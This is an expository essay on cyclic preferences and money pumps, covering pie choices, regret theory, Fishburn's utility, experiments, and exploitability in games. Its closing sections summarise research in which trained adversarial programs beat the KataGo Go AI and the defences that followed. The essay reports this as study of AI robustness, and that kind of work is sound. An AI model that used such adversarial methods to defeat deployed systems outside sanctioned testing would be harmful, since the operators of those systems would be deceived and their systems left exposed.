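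The probabilities for the pies can be the same as for the runners or the portfolios. But a bettor gets nothing for backing a fast runner who loses, while a customer who picks the second-best pie on the tray still gets to eat a delicious pie. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also make this point with films. Most people would rather see a good film that isn't the best in town than a mediocre one that is.

Counting how often one pie is tastier than another ignores how much tastier it is. Suppose one pie always gives 3 units of satisfaction, while another gives 2 units on two days out of three and 30 on the third. Blyth's criterion selects the first pie because it is better two thirds of the time, even though the second gives more than 11 units on average.

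Blyth's other example, the one with three finishing orders, also has a version with pies. A customer always takes apple when the choice is apple or cherry. One day the cafeteria also has blueberry, and he asks for cherry because he reasons that it is now the most likely of the three to be the best.

The equivalent switch from A to C was correct for a bettor. To test it for the customer, suppose the tastiest pie each day gives 3 units of satisfaction, the next 2 and the last 1, and the order varies with the same probabilities as the runners' finishing order. Apple then gives 2.25 units on average, blueberry 1.95 and cherry 1.80. If he wants to maximize his average satisfaction, he should take apple whether or not blueberry is available.

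Blyth found that the rule "choose whichever is most likely to be better" conflicts with transitivity, and he took this as a reason to doubt transitivity. John Pratt, a statistician who commented on Blyth's paper, thought that all of these examples instead exposed the weakness of a rule that had seemed plausible.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth because they think people have a right to maximise whatever they want. They think the pie example seems paradoxical only because hardly anyone has the psychology it requires.

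Pratt's objection is persuasive about pies, where the criterion of choosing the likelier winner is at best a poor guide for someone who wants to enjoy dessert. The objection doesn't apply to the bettor or the broker, though. When there is a fixed prize for being ahead, choosing the option most likely to be ahead is the same as maximising expected utility. The criterion doesn't conflict with transitivity there, so there is no need to give up either.

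Broome's rule leads to the same division. If a customer cares only about how her pie tastes, an apple pie chosen over blueberry and an apple pie chosen over cherry are the same option, and her preferences really do cycle. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that cyclic preferences can be rational when people weigh several criteria, such as price and quality. But he considers it irrational for a man who cares only about taste to prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana.

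The customer can also be pumped in a way that the bettor can't. Suppose she has a boxed cherry pie to eat this evening and follows Blyth's criterion in every exchange. She pays 10 cents to swap it for blueberry, 10 cents to swap the blueberry for apple, and 10 cents to swap the apple for cherry. She now has 30 cents less and a cherry pie that is no more likely to taste good than the one she started with. The bettor refused to swap a ticket on A for one on C because C wasn't running. The customer has no such reason to refuse, since she can eat a cherry pie whichever pie she gives up for it.

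Even if she foresaw the whole series and chose once from all three pies, this wouldn't protect her from the pump by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz in which the payment comes first. At each offer she chooses between two known results, so her preferences between pairs are enough to make her pay.

Peter Fishburn, who developed a theory of choice without the transitivity axiom, was unimpressed by such arguments. In a passage that Poddiakov quotes, he called the money pump "a clever device" that applies transitive thinking to an intransitive world. He compared people who reject intransitive preferences to physicists who might have rejected non-Euclidean geometry to keep Newton's simpler mechanics.

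The complaint is fair if someone uses the pump against the bettor. The races she bets on contain a cycle, and a critic who assumed that A must be worth the same in every race would wrongly expect her to lose money. The complaint is less convincing for the pies, because no step of the pump with the payment first depends on the customer's preferences being transitive.

Some people also care about more than the taste. Bar-Hillel and Margalit mention someone who would rather be the best-dressed person in a shabby crowd than wear slightly better clothes and be outshone. A customer might similarly enjoy a pie more knowing it was better than the one she turned down, or be upset to learn it was worse. The rejected pie may then reasonably be part of the description of what she gets. It is harder to decide whether this kind of regret should excuse a cycle than whether a bettor may care about winning.

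## Preferences that do cycle, and how to recognise them

The cafeteria customer who follows Blyth's criterion has cyclic preferences, but hardly anyone chooses pies that way. People may have cyclic preferences for more ordinary reasons, such as regret or a habit of ignoring small differences. Economists and psychologists have developed theories of such preferences and looked for them in experiments since the 1950s.

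### Regret

Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states of the world occurs.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Like the three funds whose payments depended on next year's economy, these gambles are equally good according to standard theories of choice. But suppose a gambler also compares her winnings with what the rejected gamble would have paid. If she takes A over B, she will be $200 behind in state 1 and $100 ahead in each of the other two. If two chances of being $100 ahead matter more to her than one chance of being $200 behind, she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A.

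For instance, she might value a difference at its square root, which is 10 for $100 and about 14.1 for $200. Choosing A over B then scores 10 + 10 − 14.1 = 5.9 across the three states, and so do the other two choices.

Someone who especially hates large regrets would have preferences that cycle in the opposite direction. If each difference is weighted by its square, being $200 behind counts for 40,000 and being $100 ahead twice counts for only 20,000, so this person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. The gambler is indifferent only if a $200 difference counts exactly twice as much as a $100 difference. Baumann's defence of cyclic preferences also relies on differences that don't add up in proportion.

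The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a general theory of choice on this idea in 1982. In their theory, an outcome that a person chose gives them less utility than if it had simply happened to them if they regret the choice, and more if they are glad of it.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit group regret with the example of the runners, because in both cases the value of an option depends on the one rejected. They conclude that a dealer can't turn the gambler into a money pump. That conclusion is less clear for the gambler than it was for the bettor. Suppose the gambler holds A after turning down B, and cares only about the gamble she turned down most recently.

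| The dealer offers | If she refuses, she holds | If she accepts, she holds |
|---|---|---|
| C for A | A, having turned down C | C, having turned down A |
| B for C | C, having turned down B | B, having turned down C |
| A for B | B, having turned down A | A, having turned down B |

Even when the description of each position includes the gamble she rejected, she prefers the result of accepting each time, so she pays three fees and ends up where she began. The dealer can do this because each offer makes her worse off before she pays anything. Once the dealer has offered C, she can no longer hold A without having turned C down. Similarly, the rock-paper-scissors opponent kept changing throws after the player had paid to change. The bettor was not vulnerable to this, because she lost nothing by refusing a ticket on a runner who wasn't in the race.

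The money pump stops if the gambler compares her winnings with what she would have won from every gamble she has turned down. Once she has seen all three gambles, each one beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin, so she has no reason to pay for another swap.

Another example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit is harder to explain by comparison with a rejected option. It concerns three things that might happen to an investor:

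- A: She bought 800 shares yesterday, and each has risen by a dollar. She is $800 richer and pleased with her decision.
- B: Shares that she hasn't touched for months have risen by $900 in total.
- C: She sold 1,000 of her 2,000 shares yesterday, and each share has risen by a dollar. She is $1,000 richer but regrets the sale.

She might prefer A to B because her satisfaction is worth more than $100, and B to C because avoiding the regret is worth more than $100. But she might prefer C to A because $200 outweighs both feelings. The satisfaction and the regret are part of the outcomes and stay the same whichever two she compares, so the cycle remains even when the outcomes are fully described. Her preferences have the same pattern as those of Mr. S., who put rank before salary until the difference in salary became large.

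### Small differences that add up

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied a simple rule that produces this pattern. An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but knows that intelligence tests are imprecise, so he chooses the candidate with the higher IQ score only if the scores differ by more than three points. Otherwise, he chooses the more experienced candidate.

| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
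|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 7 |
| B | 117 | 3 |
| C | 120 | 0 |

When two candidates' scores are close, the employer picks the one with more experience, so he picks A over B and B over C. But C scores five points higher than A, so he picks C over A. He isn't competing with anyone, and A is the same candidate whether the alternative is B or C.

Tversky did not consider such a rule irrational, because it saves effort. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare it to rounding in arithmetic. They suggest that the employer may have a transitive preference that he would discover with more effort, and that the rule misorders only candidates who are nearly equal. This is plausible if he would revise his choices when someone pointed out the cycle. If he would stand by all three choices, it is hard to see what the hidden preference would be.

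A chooser can also go round in a circle by giving more weight to information that both options have in common. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found this tendency in an experiment in 1974. Suppose a committee member must award a scholarship on the basis of incomplete school records:

| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | no mark |
| Y | B | no mark | A |
| Z | no mark | A | B |

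X and Y both have marks in English, where X did better. Y and Z both have marks in history, where Y did better. Z and X both have marks in maths, where Z did better. If the shared subject decides every comparison, the committee member prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

### A number for every pair

A utility function can't represent any of these cycles, because it gives each option a single number. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives each pair of options a number instead. The agent prefers x to y if f(x, y) is positive, prefers y to x if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. Exchanging the two options reverses the sign:

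f(y, x) = −f(x, y).

Mathematicians call a function with this property skew-symmetric. Ordinary utility is the special case in which f(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The numbers around a circle then always add up to zero:

[u(A) − u(B)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(C) − u(A)] = 0.

Suppose f(A, B) is positive when an agent prefers A to B. If f(A, B) is the difference in utility u(A) − u(B), then f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) sum to zero, so they can't all be positive and the agent can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fishburn's function does not have to take this form, so all three values can be positive and the preferences can cycle.

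To compare two lotteries, Fishburn takes every pair of outcomes, one from each lottery, multiplies f for that pair by the product of the two probabilities, and adds up the results. He proves that an agent's preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy three axioms, none of which requires transitivity. One of the axioms, convexity, implies that an agent who prefers a lottery to each of two others also prefers it to any random mixture of them. The function f is unique except for its unit of measurement.

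Fishburn gives an example about pay rises:

- P: a 90% chance of a 6% rise
- Q: a 72% chance of an 8% rise
- R: a 61% chance of a 10% rise

He thinks it would not be unreasonable to prefer P to Q and Q to R, because a better chance of getting a rise matters more than a slightly larger rise, and yet to prefer R to P, because 10% is so much more than 6%. In his numerical version, f depends only on the gap between the two rises. It is 1.2 for a gap of two percentage points, 3 for four, 6 for six, 8 for eight and 9.8 for ten.

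| P gives | Q gives | Probability | f | Probability × f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8% | 0.648 | −1.2 | −0.778 |
| 6% | nothing | 0.252 | 6 | 1.512 |
| nothing | 8% | 0.072 | −8 | −0.576 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

The total is positive (0.158), so the agent prefers P to Q. The same calculation gives 0.046 for Q over R and 0.139 for R over P. This agent always prefers a larger rise to a smaller one when both are certain, and its preferences cycle only among the lotteries.

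### The same table as a game and as a preference

The payoff table of rock-paper-scissors is also skew-symmetric. For example, paper earns 1 against rock, and rock earns −1 against paper. Every symmetric zero-sum game has a table of this form. So the same table can describe either a game between two people with transitive preferences or one person's cyclic preferences, which may be partly why people confuse the two.

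The table below shows how close the resemblance is for the three portfolios. Each entry is the probability that the row portfolio pays more than the column portfolio, minus the probability that it pays less. For example, A pays more than B with probability 2/3, so its margin over B is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/9 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/9 | −1/3 | 0 |

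Each portfolio has a positive margin over one of the others, so none is unbeaten. But a random mixture of the three can be. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C, and suppose that the mixture has an average margin of zero against each portfolio:

- against A: −b/3 + c/9 = 0, so c = 3b
- against B: a/3 − c/3 = 0, so a = c
- against C: −a/9 + b/3 = 0, so a = 3b

The probabilities must add up to 1, so 3b + b + 3b = 1, and the mixture is 3/7 A, 1/7 B and 3/7 C. In Fishburn's general formula for three options in a cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the smallest weight because the margin between C and A is the smallest.

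Now suppose two brokers, who both prefer more money to less, choose portfolios at the same time, and the one whose portfolio pays less gives the other a dollar. The table shows the row broker's expected winnings, and the mixture is the equilibrium of the game. If one broker uses it, the other's expected winnings are zero whichever of the three portfolios they choose.

Alternatively, let A, B and C be the apple, blueberry and cherry pies, with the same probabilities of tasting better than one another. The table then shows how strongly the customer who follows Blyth's criterion prefers each pie to each of the others. She has no opponent, and the mixture is a lottery that gives her an apple pie with probability 3/7, a blueberry pie with probability 1/7 and a cherry pie with probability 3/7. She does not prefer any pie, or any other lottery over the pies, to this one.

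Fishburn uses this result, which Germain Kreweras first proved in 1961, to answer the objection that someone with cyclic preferences can't make a sensible choice from the whole set. The customer can choose the lottery. But the lottery then gives her a particular pie, so it protects her only if she can't trade afterwards. If she gets apple, she would rather have cherry, and she will pay a little to swap if someone offers.

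If a broker in the game holds A and expects his rival to use the equilibrium mixture, C is worth no more to him than A, so unlike the customer, he won't pay to swap. The customer and the broker have the same table and the same mixture, but only the customer has cyclic preferences. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite table of this form has an unbeaten mixture, so finding one doesn't show whether the numbers in the table are one person's preferences or the results of a contest between two.

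### Early evidence from people

The mathematician Kenneth May published one of the first experiments on cyclic preferences in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Wealth | Looks | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | well off | plain | very intelligent |
| Y | poor | very good looking | intelligent |
| Z | rich | good looking | fairly intelligent |

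X is better than Y on two of three qualities, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, and all 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. As Fishburn points out, students choosing at random would have produced about as many cycles in the other direction. The 17 apparently preferred whichever option was better on most of the qualities. This is majority rule with qualities in place of voters, and it produces the same cycle as Condorcet's three voters, except that here each student's own preferences were cyclic.

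The other 45 students ranked the partners transitively, 21 of them by intelligence alone, so most of May's students did not count qualities in this way. But the rule is more tempting when one option is better in nearly every respect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine options that differ in a dozen equally important ways. It would be natural to prefer an option that is better than another in 11 of the 12, yet with twelve options even this rule can lead to a cycle.

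In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" under specified experimental conditions. Across one set of five gambles, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24.

Some people preferred the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, where the chances of winning differ by only 1/24. But when they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference of 4/24 was too large to ignore, and they preferred the $4.00 gamble. The employer's rule would produce the same pattern. Tversky selected participants who already seemed to choose this way, so his results show that he could predict their cycles, but not how common such people are.

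Another pattern appears when people choose between gambles and also put a price on them. Fishburn offered several groups a choice between a 90% chance of $30 and a 30% chance of $100. Most people preferred the first, but they would have sold it for about $25 and the second for about $27. Taken at face value, these answers form a cycle. They prefer the $30 gamble to the $100 gamble, the $100 gamble to $26 in cash, and $26 in cash to the $30 gamble.

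Economists and psychologists have found such "preference reversals" repeatedly, even in experiments designed to eliminate them. But they may not be cycles in a single set of preferences. People may focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price than when choosing, so the prices may not predict what they would pick if someone offered them the $26.

### Rankings that change and answers that slip

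People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice. This makes cyclic preferences hard to identify, because someone who never has them can still make choices that form a cycle.

Suppose someone's ranking of three options changes with her mood. A third of the time she ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C and C over A just as often. Her most frequent choices form a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

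Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober examined this possibility in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011). They modelled people's choices as a mixture of transitive rankings and found that this model could account for the data from many of the experiments other researchers had designed to produce cycles.

Such a mixture limits a person's choice probabilities in a way that an experiment can check. Each transitive ranking, like a voter's ranking, agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle. So if a person draws a ranking from the same mixture for every choice, her probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2. The person with changing moods is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2.

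Researchers can also mistake cyclic preferences for transitive ones. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider someone who compares two random options by imagining one possible result of each and choosing the better, and who imagines new results for every pair. They prove that this person's choices among three options will form a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. The three portfolios reach this maximum. The probability of a cycle is 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 in one direction and 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 in the other, which adds up to 8/27. A researcher who sees few cycles therefore can't conclude that people have a stable transitive ranking, because this person has no ranking and still avoids cycles most of the time.

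Group averages can show a cycle when no individual's preferences cycle, and they can hide cycles that individuals do have. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives two examples, each with three equal groups of people.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| First third | X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X |
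| Second third | Y over Z, Z over X, Y over X | Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z |
| Final third | Z over X, X over Y, Z over Y | X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z |
| Choices of the majority | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | X over Y, Y over Z, X over Z |

Two thirds of these people have cyclic preferences, but their cycles run in opposite directions and cancel out, so the majorities look perfectly transitive.

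The remaining explanation is error. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, estimated how often people make mistakes in different choices. A model in which some people had cyclic preferences fitted their data no better than one in which everyone had transitive preferences but sometimes made mistakes.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the mathematics of nontransitive dice to look for better examples. They designed sets of three lotteries and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between them in pairs. The students made every choice twice, with other tasks in between, and each was paid according to one randomly selected answer. Every lottery had three equally likely prizes. These were the prizes in the set that produced the most cycles:

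| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X will probably pay more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X, with the same probabilities as the three portfolios. But unlike the broker, the students received only what their chosen lottery paid, with no reward for beating the one they rejected, so a cycle in their choices would be harder to reconcile with coherent preferences.

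About 59% of the students' answers to this set were cyclic. The average across ten such sets was 26.5%, compared with 6% in a control set that resembled the gambles in earlier research. Two findings suggested that carelessness was not the only cause of these cycles. Of the three-answer patterns that students repeated on both occasions, 32% were cycles. The students who changed their answers least often had more cycles than the others, 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6.

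Students who always chose the option more likely to win would have chosen X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction, with Y chosen over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Regret theory predicts this direction if people give disproportionate weight to large regrets. On average, 19% of the answers formed this cycle and 7% formed the first.

Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that assumes each person has a fixed pattern of preferences but makes random errors, at a different rate for each question. The model estimates the error rates from how often people changed their answers, and uses them to estimate how many people have each pattern. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of the regret cycle in three of the 11 sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had it. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. There was much less evidence that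 students were choosing the likelier winner. In the set shown above, 26 students made the regret cycle both times, and none repeated the opposite cycle.

The 51% is the least reliable of these estimates, because the model fitted that set badly and the other two well. Thirty-three students made the regret cycle the first time but not the second, while only 13 did the reverse. Between the two rounds, Butler and Pogrebna asked the students to rank all three lotteries, which forced them to put the options in a transitive order. Birnbaum suggests that this task may have changed their preferences.

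In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) accepted that the evidence for regret cycles was stronger. He wrote that he and Pogrebna had not predicted a direction because their lotteries combined features that could push people in either direction. He also argued that theorists should state where transitive theories of choice don't apply, since someone who wants to earn more than a rival does worse by obeying transitivity. That argument concerns the broker, who ranks her chances of a reward transitively. The students had no rival, so their cycles are a better challenge to these theories as descriptions of behaviour.

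These cycles were less common in later experiments. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, describes a study in which 22 people answered questions about four of these sets 60 times each. Most people's preferences were transitive. One person's choices fitted the likelier-winner rule, and six others had cyclic preferences in at least one set some of the time. In a new experiment, 220 people judged each pair four times, and only about 3% of the preference patterns were intransitive after correcting for error. Birnbaum says a sceptic might think this too few to base a theory on.

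Even a choice that people reliably get wrong need not produce a cycle. *Risky decision making* (2016) tested three gambles:

| Gamble | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| B | $96 (90%), $12 (10%) |
| C | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

Gamble A is plainly better than gamble B, and B is plainly better than gamble C, but many undergraduates choose C over A. Their preferences would be cyclic if they noticed the better gamble in the two easy comparisons but missed it in the hard one, between A and C. Once the researchers allowed for errors, very few participants, if any, had this cycle.

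Together, these experiments make it likely that a minority of people have cyclic preferences among carefully chosen options. They give little reason to expect such preferences in most choices. The estimates also depend heavily on the options and on how researchers separate preferences from mistakes.

### Cycles in the judgments used to train language models

The difference between one person's cycle and a majority's cycle also matters for language models. Developers often train these models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If different annotators judge different pairs, the pooled judgements can put answer A over B, B over C and C over A even though every annotator has a transitive ranking, as each of Condorcet's voters did. Developers commonly use these judgements to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, and such scores can't reproduce a cycle,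 whether it came from one annotator or from the group.

A language model can also act as the judge. If the same model, with the same instructions, repeatedly picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the cycle can't come from combining the judgments of different annotators. But the model's answers may vary between runs, and they may depend on which text comes first. A researcher would need to repeat every comparison in both orders before concluding that the judge had a cyclic preference. Even then, the cycle would be in the model's judgments of quality, which need not match what the model would choose when pursuing a goal of its own.

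### A test for telling the two apart

Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest asking whether the experience of having an option depends on what the person gave up for it. They also observe that ranking options by their chance of winning a fixed prize always gives a transitive order if the competition stays the same. These two points lead to a practical test. Offer one agent the options in pairs, and keep three things the same throughout:

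- **The rival.** If the agent is competing, the opponent's option must not depend on which pair is on offer.
- **The agent's beliefs.** The agent should have the same information before every choice, including the same expectations about what an opponent will do.
- **The fate of the rejected option.** Nobody else should receive it, and the agent should not find out what it would have paid.

Then see whether the choices still form a cycle.

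The broker's choices no longer cycle if her rival always holds a bond that pays 2.5, whichever two portfolios she is comparing. B always pays more than the bond, A does with probability 2/3, and C with probability 1/3, so she prefers B to A, A to C, and B to C.

The researcher could test the gambler who feels regret by using a separate draw to decide the payoff of her chosen gamble and never playing the other one. If her cycle came only from regret over known results, she should become indifferent among the three gambles, because they all offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

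| Chooser | What varies from pair to pair | Choices once it is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors player who assumes the opponent holds the other move | The opponent's expected move | No cycle |
| Broker | The portfolio she has to beat | No cycle |
| Gambler who regrets known results | What she learns she could have won | No cycle |
| Employer who ignores small differences in IQ | Nothing | Still a cycle |
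| Customer who follows Blyth's criterion for pies | Nothing | Still a cycle |

The test doesn't show whether a remaining cycle is irrational, and it can't be applied to everyone. Maurice, for example, thinks staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, and no experimenter can offer him that choice while hiding what he is turning down. In a case like his, someone has to judge whether that difference is a good reason for a different preference.

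The researcher should also repeat each choice several times, with other questions in between, to rule out errors and changes of mood. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A nine times out of ten each, over enough repetitions to trust these rates. The three rates add up to 2.7. If the agent's moods only switched it among transitive rankings in stable proportions, the rates could add up to at most 2, so mood changes of that kind could not have produced the cycle.

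## Two ways an opponent can exploit an agent

Game theorists and decision theorists mean different things by "exploitable." Game theorists use it for someone who always throws rock, because that strategy is predictable. Decision theorists use it for Mr. S., whose cyclic preferences lead him to pay to trade his way through three jobs and back to the first. An agent can be predictable without having cyclic preferences, and vice versa.

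### Losing to the best reply

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is how far its average payoff against the opponent's best reply falls below the value of the game. The value is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, since neither side has an advantage.

If someone throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then replying with rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. The exploitability of the mix is the largest of these three numbers.

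| Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | paper | 1 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | paper | 0.25 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | paper | 0.20 |
| one third each | all equally good | 0 |

The three numbers add up to zero, so the largest is positive unless all of them are zero. They are all zero only when r, p and s are equal, so the even mix is the only one that no opponent can exploit.

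These figures assume the opponent knows the probabilities but not the next throw. Someone who throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time, yet an opponent who notices the pattern wins every round.

Exploitability measures how much a strategy could lose, which may be more than it is losing now. A player who always throws rock breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly. To profit from the rock player, the opponent has to switch to a mix that can itself be exploited. For example, throwing paper half the time and the other moves a quarter each wins 0.25 a round on average against rock, but would lose 0.25 a round if the player switched to scissors.

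### Losing through one's own preferences

In a money pump, by contrast, the agent's own preferences cause the loss. The department head only has to know which job Mr. S. prefers in each pair and be able to offer it. He doesn't compete with Mr. S. or guess a hidden choice.

| | Exploitation in a game | Money pump |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponent must know | The player's next move, or the probabilities behind it | Which options the agent prefers to which |
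| What the agent loses | Payoff, often only on average | Money, for certain |
| What prevents it | Mixing unpredictably, or predicting the opponent better | Revised preferences |

A player who always throws rock is certain to lose to an opponent who always throws paper, so a guaranteed loss doesn't prove that someone is being money-pumped. Advance warning would let this player avoid the loss, but it doesn't protect Mr. S. from the pump in which he pays first.

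The remedies also differ. Mr. S. would stop trading if he came to prefer A to C. Tossing a coin before each offer would only slow his losses, and predicting the department head better wouldn't stop them. The rock player can keep the same goal of winning and only has to play differently.

### Each fault without the other

Suppose Dan prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. He is as confident that his opponent favours scissors as if he had already watched 1,000 throws, all of them scissors. He then uses fictitious play, adding each new throw to this count.

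The opponent throws paper every time. After n rounds, Dan's estimate of the probability of scissors is 1,000/(1,000 + n), and his estimate for paper is n/(1,000 + n). Rock looks better to him than scissors as long as 1,000 − n is greater than n, so he throws rock for 500 rounds and loses them all. When he switches to scissors, an opponent who knows how he counts can switch to rock at the same time and keep winning.

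Dan's preferences are coherent throughout. He loses because he treats an opponent who is adapting to him as one with fixed habits.

Eva has the opposite problem. She prefers figs to plums, plums to pears, and pears to figs, so a fruit seller could use her as a money pump. At rock-paper-scissors, however, she rolls a die to choose each throw. Whatever her opponent does, she wins, draws and loses with probability 1/3 each, so she loses nothing on average, even to an opponent who knows her taste in fruit.

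Eva's preference cycle must be about something other than the game's results. If her preferences among winning, drawing and losing were cyclic, no payoff numbers could represent them, and the usual definition of exploitability wouldn't apply.

Some writers use "money pump" for losses like Dan's. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) uses the term for a game against a predictor that has read the agent's source code. In each round the agent picks one of two boxes. The predictor, which is always right, has put −$1 in the box it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other.

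Casper's agent follows causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. Let x be the agent's probability that box A holds the −$1. The agent then values A at 3 − 4x dollars and B at 4x − 1 dollars. These values add up to 2, so whatever x is, at least one box looks worth a dollar or more. The agent therefore keeps playing and loses a dollar every time.

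Casper blames the agent's losses on a "causal delusion" about the value of the game. The agent prefers more money to less, so its preferences are not cyclic. It could stop losing by recognising that the predictor will foresee its choice and declining to play. It could also choose by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, which would earn it a dollar a round on average. Both are remedies for a predictable strategy, so the agent is being exploited in the game theorist's sense.

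### A Go program that loses to a weaker one

A well-known example comes from Go, a board game in which computers have beaten the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversaries, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that beats it consistently gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

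The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. After the researchers added a simple rule to KataGo's play, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary with about 14% of KataGo's computing power, and it also beat the original KataGo when KataGo looked ahead.

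| KataGo's look-ahead per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. If the two sides take each colour equally often, the value of the match is 0 by symmetry. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a win rate of 97.3% is an average gain of about 0.95 per game, out of a possible 1.

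The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public Go server it played over 2,300 games and earned a novice's rank. (It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have handicapped it, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.)

KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make a cycle unlikely at KataGo's level. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it distinguishes an opponent that exploits a particular weakness from one that is better at Go overall.

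Results between strong players do not always show such weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a card game, where programs that did about equally well against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Each score came from a single training run.

### Why the Go cycle is not a cycle in KataGo's preferences

KataGo is one of the three players in this cycle. It doesn't rank them, and the results are consistent with every player preferring to win. To find a cyclic preference in KataGo, a researcher would have to see it choose, for instance, move A over B, B over C, and C over A in the same position with the same amount of look-ahead. The match results contain no evidence of this. KataGo's neural network also gives each position a single estimated chance of winning, and a ranking by such numbers can't have a cycle.

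The estimates were badly wrong. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the decisive loss. Like KataGo, Dan ranked the outcomes sensibly but misjudged how likely they were.

(Researchers call the main attack "cyclic" because of a pattern of stones on the board. The name has nothing to do with a cycle of strategies or preferences.)

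### What the later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the old adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. The table shows how often the defended programs lost.

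| Defence | Against older adversaries | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Never lost to the original adversary | 65% at 4,096 visits; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits to one adversary; 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits to the original adversary | 78% at 65,536 visits |

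The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of its games in the first row won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. The one that won 81% in the second row won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But new attacks often took much less computing power than the defences. The second-row adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat.

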